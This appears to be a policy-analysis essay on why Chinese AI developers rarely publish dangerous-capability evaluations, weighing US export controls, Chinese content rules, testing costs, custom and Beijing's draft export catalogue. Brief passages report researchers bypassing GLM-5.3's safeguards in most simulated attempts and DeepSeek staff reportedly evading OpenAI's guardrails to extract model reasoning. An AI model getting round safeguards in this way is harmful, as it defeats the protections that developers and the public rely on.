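How American readers interpret a Chinese developer's silence depends on p, the probability they assign to its having tested. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), promised red-teaming to identify severe threats and transparency about what their frontier models can do. A reader who trusted those promises would set p high and regard silence as a bad sign. But Chinese signatories of the similar Seoul commitments had not kept them by late 2025, and a reader who knew that might reasonably assume that many had tested nothing. The South China Morning Post's story that DeepSeek had completed an unpublished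 evaluation should raise p for DeepSeek in particular.

Outside tests put more pressure on a silent developer than pledges do. In *Module 4*, a Duke University lecture, Jiang (2025) notes that bad news from other sources makes a firm more likely to disclose its own. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and produce such news without the developer's help. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Readers with a measurement like that no longer need to estimate the model's danger from the developer's silence.

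Developers decide whether to test, though the worked example leaves it to chance. Under its assumptions, a developer should always test in secret if the test is cheap, because it can publish a good result and bury a bad one. With p at 0.5, readers would put an untested developer's danger at 0.586, but a secret tester's at only 0.414 on average. A developer that ran no tests therefore either found them expensive, feared a leak, or never thought about what readers would infer. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) studied sellers who choose their own tests and concluded that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. A developer following that logic would rather announce that its model had fallen below a risk threshold than publish the score.

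### Adding a cost of publishing

Export controls enter this theory as a cost of publishing. In Verrecchia's 1983 version, which Smith's Stanford lecture sets out (*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*), everyone knows that the firm has the information, but disclosing it has a fixed cost, c. Here c is on the same scale as danger, so a cost of 0.1 hurts the developer as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous. A developer at the threshold, t, is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c. If c is 0.1, the most dangerous fifth of developers stay silent even though every reader knows that they have tested. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

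Lack of testing and the cost of publishing can also combine to keep developers silent. If half of developers have tested and c is 0.1, tested developers publish only results below 0.482, instead of below 0.586 with no cost. This matters for the hardest case in the record, the absence of any results on autonomous AI research. Without a cost, a developer whose tests showed its model was safer than average would always publish, because t is never below 0.5. Chinese models were probably not alarming in this field in mid-2026, so their developers' silence suggests that they had not tested, that publishing had some cost, or that they expected no reward for looking safe.

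Silence alone can't show which of these explanations is right. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models the cost of disclosure as random and treats Dye's theory as the special case in which the cost is zero for a manager who has the information and infinite for one who doesn't. Outsiders can tell the two explanations apart only when they learn whether the tests exist. Smith recommends explaining silence by costs where managers clearly have the information, and by Dye's doubt where it is unclear whether they do. By that rule, the export-control hypothesis will look stronger if Chinese developers turn out to test routinely and still don't publish.

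A fixed disclosure cost is a crude model of US scrutiny, because an alarming result should draw a stronger response than a dull one. Smith describes a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer in which a third party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so when the firm's news is better. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which the firm discloses only middling results. Similarly, a developer might publish a hacking score high enough to interest customers but too low to worry American officials. Z.ai's 43.2% on CyberGym for GLM-5 fits this pattern, but the 84.5% it published for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 doesn't.

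### Whether a reassuring result would help

In the worked example, readers believe whatever a developer publishes, but low danger scores are harder to believe than high ones. A model can't complete an attack that is beyond its abilities, but a tester can easily get a low score from a capable model by using bad prompts, few attempts or no tools. A low score would help a suspected developer most, but it is also the result the developer could most easily produce by not trying.

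It would help to bring in outsiders, as DeepSeek did when it hired Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, but how much depends on what they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside evaluators working inside AI companies, describes a range from publishing nothing to detailed ongoing reports. Announcing only that an assessment took place carries little risk for the developer, but it doesn't tell the public what the evaluators found and could create a false sense of security. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that Chinese and American scientists should develop independent checks that work without political trust and don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Such checks would remove much of the difficulty of believing developers' claims, but Dong concedes that their benchmarks, tools and rules are far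 from settled.

Even a result that officials believe may earn no leniency. If they restrict every developer whose model they rate above 0.3 for danger, a developer that proves its model is a 0.5 when they suspected a 0.7 looks safer but still faces restrictions. CNAS's proposal to judge Chinese models by what they can do implies a fixed threshold of this kind. Chip controls cover all of China, so if officials set them according to the most dangerous Chinese model they know of, a developer can't earn an exemption by proving that its own model is harmless.

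Officials may also restrict a company for reasons unrelated to assessed danger, such as its military customers, its use of smuggled chips or its distillation of American models. A biology score has no bearing on these reasons, so Δp is zero, and the developer gains nothing by reassuring officials and loses nothing by alarming them.

Experiments also suggest that silence works better than Grossman and Milgrom predicted. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), volunteers played a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing. Washington's specialists are probably more suspicious than these volunteers, since CNAS noticed the missing biology tests and complained about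 them, but an ordinary customer choosing a coding assistant may not notice that anything is missing.

The unravelling that the theory predicts has not happened in the AI industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The other nine included Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek. The index suggests a deterrent unrelated to export controls, which is that customers harmed by the risks a company reports could sue it. Some American companies have stayed silent under much less suspicion from the US government, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect Chinese companies to have published.

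### What other readers might offer

The stronger reasons to publish come from readers who have no say over export controls. Chinese developers have little to gain from such reports at home, but the reports could help them win foreign customers. A European bank that wanted to use a Chinese model might have to justify the choice to its regulator, and it could cite a published evaluation. According to the transparency index, investors, the media and the public rely on published results to decide which models are useful.

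This gain is easy to exaggerate. A bank worries about hidden flaws and leaked data, and a test of whether a model could help make a pathogen reveals little about either. If the model is open-weight, the bank may also get it from a hosting company, which would then collect the revenue from the trust the developer had built. The customers most likely to care about such tests are those who might be liable if criminals misused their copy of the model, and they would also want to know about its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing how a company stress-tested its safeguards can reassure outsiders, but that companies may be reluctant to do so if the results show weak protection. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a full report from its developer could frighten these customers away.

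Security teams are a better market, because a model that finds vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. A high score on a hacking test therefore advertises the model to defenders. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Venustech, had already worked with Z.ai on the model's field tests, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Companies like these could also be paying customers.

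A developer with this commercial motive should publish its high scores to attract security teams, whereas one trying to reassure officials that its models are safe should publish its low ones. The market is also mainly for cyber capabilities, because few customers would pay more for a model that had proved helpful with biological weapons. If sales persuade Chinese developers to publish, cyber results should appear first and biology results much later. The only score in the Future of Life Institute's table for mid-2026 was Z.ai's on CyberGym, which is consistent with the sales motive.

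By publishing, a developer can also influence how others describe its model instead of leaving the first description to its critics. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relayed Z.ai's figures to security professionals, including its count of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 projects, but it added that the model had done less well on other security and coding benchmarks.

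The influence may not last. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 about five weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic, a competitor, published one on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, agreed with Z.ai that the model was strong at hacking. But they said Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards, and they used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

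## The case that the silence has other causes

Amazon, Meta and Mistral don't have to fear a US chip embargo, yet they have also launched models without publishing dangerous-capability results. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have kept quiet for the same reasons. Five causes unrelated to the US government could explain the silence in China: regulators who check for something else, models too weak to be worth reporting on, the cost of testing, the lack of a custom of publishing, and fear of the Chinese government.

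These causes affect different parts of the developer's calculation. B, the benefit of publishing, stays small because regulators demand little and companies have no custom of publishing. The cost of testing lowers p, the chance that a company has run the test. Fear of Beijing adds a second Δp × L term, for restrictions imposed by the Chinese government.

### What Chinese regulators check

The main Chinese rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 lists what a service may not generate, including content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 17 requires any provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator.

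China's cybersecurity standards committee spelled out the assessment in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A provider has to do the following, among other things:

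- write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups;
- draw at least 1,000 of them at random and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

None of these tests measures whether a model can break into a network, help with a pathogen or copy itself. A company with a small safety team will naturally assign it to the tests the company must pass, and the regulator punishes failure. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a clean-up campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI news digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

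But passing the exam doesn't stop a company from testing for other things. American developers began publishing dangerous-capability results in 2023, before any American law required it. TC260-003 also alerted Chinese compliance departments to such capabilities. It advises providers to be wary of AI that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. The content rules explain why no Chinese developer had to publish such results, but not why hardly any chose to. They also apply equally to every company that serves the Chinese public, so they can't explain why Z.ai published a CyberGym score while DeepSeek and Alibaba published nothing.

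### Whether there was anything to report

A developer whose model can't help an attacker has little to announce. CNAS's findings suggest that Chinese companies were roughly in this position in cybersecurity until 2026. A report that a model had failed at hacking would win no customers and draw attention to the American lead.

The timing of Z.ai's disclosure fits this explanation well. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai had a comparable model, GLM-5.3, four months later. *大模型可挖掘浏览器未知漏洞！网络安全概念异动，绿盟科技20CM涨停* (2026), from the financial news site Caiwen, relayed Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack on a software flaw from start to finish. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could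 easily be due to chance. Z.ai thus began to publish in detail about hacking when it first had a model that was strikingly good at it.

The explanation is much weaker for biology. Soon after DeepSeek became famous, outside researchers found that its R1 model beat the average human expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. DeepSeek therefore had a biology result worth reporting, but by June 2026 it still hadn't published one.

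A company can't be sure that its model is weak without testing it, and once it has tested, publishing an unremarkable result takes little effort. The leading American developers publish such results for autonomous AI research. So weak models can explain the silence only if something else, such as the cost of testing or the lack of a custom of publishing, also discouraged companies from reporting unremarkable results.

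### What a test costs

A thorough evaluation takes far more resources than running a public set of questions. For biology, a developer needs scientists who know which steps in making a weapon are hard, questions whose answers aren't already on the internet, and a secure place to keep them, because good test material could help an attacker. For cybersecurity, it needs realistic networks that are cut off from the internet. Tests of autonomy may run for many hours on chips that the company also needs for training and for customers. People told Asia Society that chip shortages squeeze out testing. That trade-off is real, and in 2024 or 2025 it could have kept a start-up from testing thoroughly.

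By the second half of 2026, the leading companies could no longer credibly claim to lack money. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares in July, according to Merits & Tree's digest. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, reported that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion). The largest annual budget that CNAS proposed for American assessments of Chinese models, $20 million, is 0.5% of what Z.ai raised in that share sale.

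Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, has also argued that testing is affordable. It wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is 'China's AI ban' about?", 2026) that training a top model takes tens of thousands of accelerator chips, but assessing its risks doesn't require training it again, so research institutes and government departments could do it. The account was defending government policy, which gave it a reason to make testing sound easy, and it ignored the shortage of specialists, which money relieves only slowly. But Concordia AI's monitoring platform supports the basic point that testing is affordable.

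Cost explains which risks are missing better than it explains which companies are silent. If it were the main obstacle, the richest companies should have published first, but Alibaba stayed silent while Z.ai, a far smaller company, published its CyberGym score. Cost should, however, make cyber results appear well before biology results, because anyone can download CyberGym, while a good biology evaluation takes experts and restricted material.

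### What other companies do

Chinese developers advertise coding scores at every launch and almost never mention biological weapons. An engineer who drafts a technical report by following the last successful one will repeat its omissions. The near-total lack of safety disclosures in SemiAnalysis's count looks more like habit than hundreds of separate decisions to conceal information.

A habit of this kind can last even if every company would be better off without it. Suppose that publishing brings a company $3 million in goodwill, but the first reports on dangerous Chinese models cause $10 million in losses from hostile press and nervous customers, split equally among the companies that publish. A company that publishes alone loses $7 million overall. If three others have already published, a fourth bears only $2.5 million of the losses and gains $0.5 million overall. In this invented example,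 both silence and openness are stable, and each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If custom is the cause, the silence should therefore end quickly once a few companies publish.

The trouble in this example could include attention from Washington. Custom is then not a wholly separate explanation, because fear of American controls might be why nobody wanted to go first. Custom explains well why the silence lasted, but not why it began in China when the leading American companies had a different habit.

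In cybersecurity the custom was already changing by October 2026, when CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, published the first results of its test for AI agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities. Tulongfeng, made by the security company 360, was the first system in the country to pass, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The test's twelve requirements cover the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. CAICT had left most developers' names out of its earlier, less flattering results, but it named the company that passed this test.

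Announcing only passes is an easy practice to start because it embarrasses nobody. It also lets a Chinese company advertise a hacking ability with an official endorsement. But 360 has been on the Entity List since 2020 and had little left to lose from US scrutiny, so its example fits the export-control hypothesis too. Investors also seem to like news of hacking abilities. On 9 October, shares in the Chinese security company NSFOCUS rose by the daily limit of 20%, which Caiwen linked to Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

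### Beijing as the feared audience

The Chinese government has also shown recently that it will restrict a Chinese AI company. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus gave it up in August, as Rong recounts. Managers who watched this happen might well want to avoid telling Beijing that their own company's model is a strategic asset or a public danger.

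China already had legal means to control technology exports. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, described two overlapping systems. One controls dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The other is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which, as CSET explains, bans the export of technologies on one list and requires official approval for those on another. Liu and colleagues noted that regulators had been examining transfers of core AI technology more and more closely since 2025.

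From June 2026, Chinese officials discussed going further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, led by the Ministry of Commerce and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls. A developer that published an alarming result about its model during those months would have strengthened the case for keeping that model in China.

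#### Announcement No. 48

The talks led to a draft, which China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

For large language models the draft has three thresholds. According to Rong, the core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

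1. its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
3. its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The second and third thresholds, size and ranking, probably matter most. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. A model that used 100 billion at a time would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so its size or ranking would probably bring it under the rules first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), and Rong puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion as well. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the top ten.

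A model of any size can also come under the rules because of its training data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on the state's most sensitive data.

The exemptions are generous to the companies that most interest American analysts. The rules don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer releasing a new open-weight model would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the developer files. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model over the internet, but the rules would cover installing one on machines abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. The burden would therefore fall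 mainly on companies that keep their weights private, such as Baidu with ERNIE 5.0.

#### The entries on hacking

Two of the AI entries directly concern cyberattacks. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the state news agency's account of a ministry spokesperson's answers, the draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, but only restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI's help. The spokesperson warned that the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and could threaten national and human security if non-state groups obtained it.

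The spokesperson didn't say whether a general-purpose model that can write a working exploit counts as banned technology. According to the full transcript of the ministry's answers, exporters must judge for themselves whether the temporary registration rules cover what they want to export. A developer that has published proof that its model is good at attacking software has less freedom to decide that the rules don't apply. It also has a strong reason to describe the skill as finding flaws, which would need a licence, rather than writing malware, which it couldn't export at all. This is an inference from the draft's wording, and no developer has said it reasoned this way.

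#### The duty to register

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. This applies when the company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership, and in any other case the ministry specifies. To register, the company gives its name, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal.

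The announcement's summary of the registration form includes nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, so registering gives a company no reason to run one. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The comment period ended on 15 November, but exporters must still register until the final catalogue takes effect, and the ministries set no date for it.

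#### Does fear of Beijing fit the record?

The best evidence for this explanation is still Chang and Hsiao's account, in which experts attributed DeepSeek's secrecy about its risk evaluation to Beijing's wariness about AI. The main evidence against it comes from Z.ai, which reportedly took part in the ministry's talks. In August, while the talks were still going on, Z.ai published a report in which it boasted of GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot published its own results in October, the month of the announcement. A company that feared Beijing above all would be unlikely to have published in those months.

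The announcement also came too late to explain why companies were silent in 2025, before Beijing had begun the talks. The draft favours open-source releases, so DeepSeek, which releases its weights, has less to fear from it than Baidu.

American companies run a similar risk with their own government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models that applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chinese companies almost certainly knew about the episode, since on 6 July a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government listed the withdrawal of the controls among the week's main news for local exporters. A Chinese manager could have concluded that publicity about a model's hacking skills is dangerous in any country whose government takes those skills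 seriously.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these causes may affect the same company. Content rules and custom could explain silence even if companies had no test results to hide, so they fit the early years, when most developers had probably tested little. Weak models and cost better explain why cyber results came before biology results. The richest company should speak first if cost is the cause, but the company with the strongest model should if the cause is weak models.

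Fear of Washington and fear of Beijing are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either would lead a company to hide its most alarming results. But companies not yet on the Entity List have the most to lose from Washington, while companies that keep their weights private have the most to lose from Beijing.

| Explanation | Who should be silent | On which risks | When the silence should end |
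|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of American controls | Companies that could still lose American chips or customers | The most alarming results on any risk | When Washington loses interest, or outsiders publish the results anyway |
| Chinese content rules | All companies, to much the same degree | All of them | When a Chinese regulator asks for the results |
| Weak models | Companies well behind the leaders | Each risk on which the model is still weak | As each model catches up, one risk at a time |
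| Cost of testing | The poorest companies, and those shortest of chips | Biology and autonomy for longest, cyber for the shortest time | As companies gain money, specialists and chips |
| Lack of custom | Nearly all companies | All of them, especially those with no paying customers | In a rush, soon after a few companies publish |
| Fear of Beijing | Companies with private weights or foreign deals under review | Cyberattacks above all | When Beijing makes clear that publishing is safe |

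## Do American restrictions rest on what developers disclose?

Fear of US restrictions makes sense as a reason for silence only if publishing a dangerous result makes those restrictions more likely or harsher. US officials usually state a reason when they restrict a company, so anyone can check whether the stated reasons have included a developer's own test results.

Before August 2026 Chinese developers had published almost no dangerous-capability results, so it proves little that American officials cited none. A more informative test is whether Washington restricted companies that had kept silent, and whether a report on hacking or biology would have strengthened its reasons for doing so.

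### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

On 16 April 2025, three months after R1 alarmed investors, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the result of a bipartisan investigation. The committee can't put a company on the Entity List or restrict a chip, since those powers belong to the Commerce Department, but it can make the case for doing so. It reported four findings:

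1. The DeepSeek app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company.
2. The chatbot covertly alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. DeepSeek very probably distilled American models to make its own, in breach of their developers' terms of use.
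4. Its model appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that need a licence for export to China.

None of these is about biological weapons, autonomous behaviour or the model's usefulness to hackers. The committee did warn that the app "creates security vulnerabilities for its users", but it meant weak protection of their data. It cited Cisco's evaluation of security risk in DeepSeek's model in a footnote, but only to support the claim that user data goes to China.

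Some of the committee's evidence about user data came from DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which the committee quoted as an admission. Researchers at Feroot Security had also found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page, though the committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data passed that way. On censorship, the committee cited a Promptfoo test that counted 1,156 questions DeepSeek censored. The committee said the chatbot suppressed or altered its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases.

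The committee relied mainly on statements from DeepSeek's competitors for its evidence of distillation. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed the guardrails on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. According to the committee, DeepSeek staff also bought dozens of accounts under aliases and used a network of international banking channels to hide the payments. The accusations are specific, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in making them, and the committee did not publish the underlying records.

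The chip count came from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be legal to sell in China, so half of the 60,000 chips are not evidence of smuggling. The committee also said that a case in Singapore, in which the authorities had charged three people, involved illegal exports to DeepSeek. It stated this with more certainty than was in its source, a Reuters story whose headline attributed the link with Nvidia chips to the media.

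The committee also cited an August 2024 engineering paper, among other sources, to show that DeepSeek had access to a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. In the paper, DeepSeek's researchers explained how to build such a cluster cheaply. A company that publishes papers to impress other engineers can thus give evidence to people who want to cut off its chips. But the privacy policy and the engineering paper have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, and the committee did not cite DeepSeek's paper on R1.

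#### What the committee recommended

The recommendations go well beyond DeepSeek. Under the heading of export controls and the risks from Chinese AI, the committee made ten:

1. Give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, more money.
2. Keep the existing controls and extend them to more chips, such as the H20, and to more chipmaking equipment.
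3. Control remote access to data centres, computing clusters and AI models that depend on American chips.
4. Let BIS define sensitive AI models by what they can do, as well as by how much computing went into them.
5. Protect and reward whistleblowers who report violations.
6. Consider making manufacturers track who ends up using their chips and equipment.
7. Scrutinise exports to places where smuggling is likely, such as Singapore.
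8. Require technology that verifies a chip's location before licensing its export to such places.
9. Set security standards that protect American developers from distillation and theft.
10. Ban the federal government from buying or using Chinese models.

A second group of proposals concerned "strategic surprise", an adversary's sudden leap in AI. The committee wanted security agencies to monitor Chinese progress towards artificial general intelligence, including the researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks behind it, and to prepare contingency plans. It also wanted the government to work with American companies on benchmarks and evaluating frontier models for safety and security.

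Recommendation 4 comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. The committee's example of a suitable definition was a model "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons". If Commerce wrote such a definition, a developer's own biology results could show that its model met it. But American export controls on models apply mainly to those that leave the United States, so the first company affected would probably be American. The recommendation would threaten a Chinese developer more directly if combined with recommendation 3, which would cover models trained on American chips wherever their developers are. Washington addressed remote access to American chips again in November 2026, with a rule that governs the supply of computing power.

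The committee's members also simplified their findings for the public. The majority's press release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), claimed that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85% of its responses. The report's figure was 85% of responses on politically sensitive topics, a much smaller claim. The majority's release also asserted that DeepSeek had trained on material unlawfully taken from American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) added the word "likely" to that claim and left out the censorship figure. A Chinese company considering whether to publish a biology score could reasonably expect the score to be quoted without its caveats.

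#### The letter to Nvidia

On the day of the report, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek, its contracts with Chinese entities that the US government had restricted, and a list of customers for certain AI chips, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the list was to cover customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, with particular attention to Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia had until 30 April to reply, and said publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

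The lawmakers reasoned from the general quality of DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek had advertised and anyone could check, that the company could not have built them without a gap in the controls. The Commerce Department had begun to require licences for more of Nvidia's chips earlier that month, so the lawmakers' report cannot have caused that restriction.

### Restrictions on Chinese companies

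The government's own decisions and accusations give a better test than the committee's, because they have legal or diplomatic consequences.

| When | What Washington did | Reason given, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Put Z.ai on the Entity List | Helping to modernise China's military through AI research (Commerce Department) |
| 2025 | An interagency committee approved a listing for DeepSeek | Support for the Chinese military and spies, and attempts to get chips through shell companies (a State Department official) |
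| Late 2025 to January 2026 | Opened sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Allowed if the chips do not serve military or security users (Commerce Department rule) |
| June 2026 | Had still not published DeepSeek's listing, Reuters reported | Avoiding tension with Beijing (unnamed sources) |
| September 2026 | Accused six Chinese developers of distillation | Copying American models (three security agencies) |

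#### Z.ai's listing

Commerce added eleven Chinese entities to the list in January 2025, ten of them (Z.ai and related companies) on the ground given in the table, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) gives the same reason for all ten, in a sentence about "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It mentions no particular model, test or publication.

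Z.ai had published no dangerous-capability results when it was added to the Entity List, so silence did not keep it off. A safety report would also have little influence on the ground for the listing, because a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether its developer works with the army. Still, "advanced" research is part of the charge, and a frightening result would be evidence that the research was advanced.

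A listing is hard to undo because, according to the notice, the committee of government departments that decides on the list needs only a majority to add a company but must be unanimous to remove one. A developer that doubted it could later persuade every department would be more cautious about publishing anything that could lead a majority to list it. The unanimity rule makes L larger in the inequality B > Δp × L, since the loss may last for many years.

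#### DeepSeek's listing

The interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), approval normally leads to publication, but this time the administration held back for fear of provoking Beijing. The committee has not published its reasons. The closest thing to an explanation is a senior State Department official's 2025 statement to Reuters, repeated by Digital Today, that DeepSeek had supported military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

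The committee approved DeepSeek's listing even though the company had published nothing about hacking, biology or autonomy. Silence had not protected Z.ai either. DeepSeek has stayed off the list since then because of diplomacy.

The pause applied to all companies. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), BIS added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. It made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026, when the old pace would have produced about seven rounds. Malay Mail (2026), carrying Reuters' report, said that companies still waiting for a listing had supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland, a NATO member. Since the administration had not listed even those companies, it is very unlikely that a benchmark score would have led to a listing.

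For a developer's calculation, this splits the chance of a listing into two steps:

chance of listing = chance that the committee approves × chance that the administration publishes an approved listing

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the committee would approve listing a company, and a 5% chance that the administration will publish any given approved listing within a year. The company's chance of being listed within the year is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. An alarming safety report that doubled the chance of approval to 80% would raise the chance of listing only to 4%. While the administration is holding listings back, a company that has not yet come before the committee has little to fear from its own report.

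The committee has already approved DeepSeek's listing, so the company's own disclosures can't make that stage any worse. Its chance of being listed is the 5% chance that the administration publishes the decision. If an alarming report raised that chance to 15%, DeepSeek's risk would rise by ten percentage points, five times the increase in the other example. These probabilities are invented, but the two stages are real. DeepSeek therefore has more reason than its rivals to worry about the political mood, and less reason to worry about what export-control specialists think of its models.

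#### Chip sales

In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them to resume, while the leading Chinese developers were saying almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. In July Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object to the resumption, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He argued that the H20 was better than anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, and that his committee's report on DeepSeek had shown these chips to be instrumental in creating R1.

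The administration then loosened the controls further, and by late January 2026 the Commerce Department had issued a rule for the more powerful H200. Sellers have to certify that the chips won't serve military purposes, and buyers may not give prohibited users, such as the military and security services, the chips or remote access to them. These conditions depend on who the customer is, so under such a rule a Chinese developer could lose its supply because it had a contract with the People's Liberation Army, but not because its model had scored well on a hacking test.

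The officials who set the chip rules do sometimes consider hacking, because Chinese military use of AI includes cyberwarfare and a model that is better at hacking is more useful to a military customer. But a developer's capability report could affect the rules only indirectly, by making officials more worried about customers they already distrusted.

#### The distillation advisory

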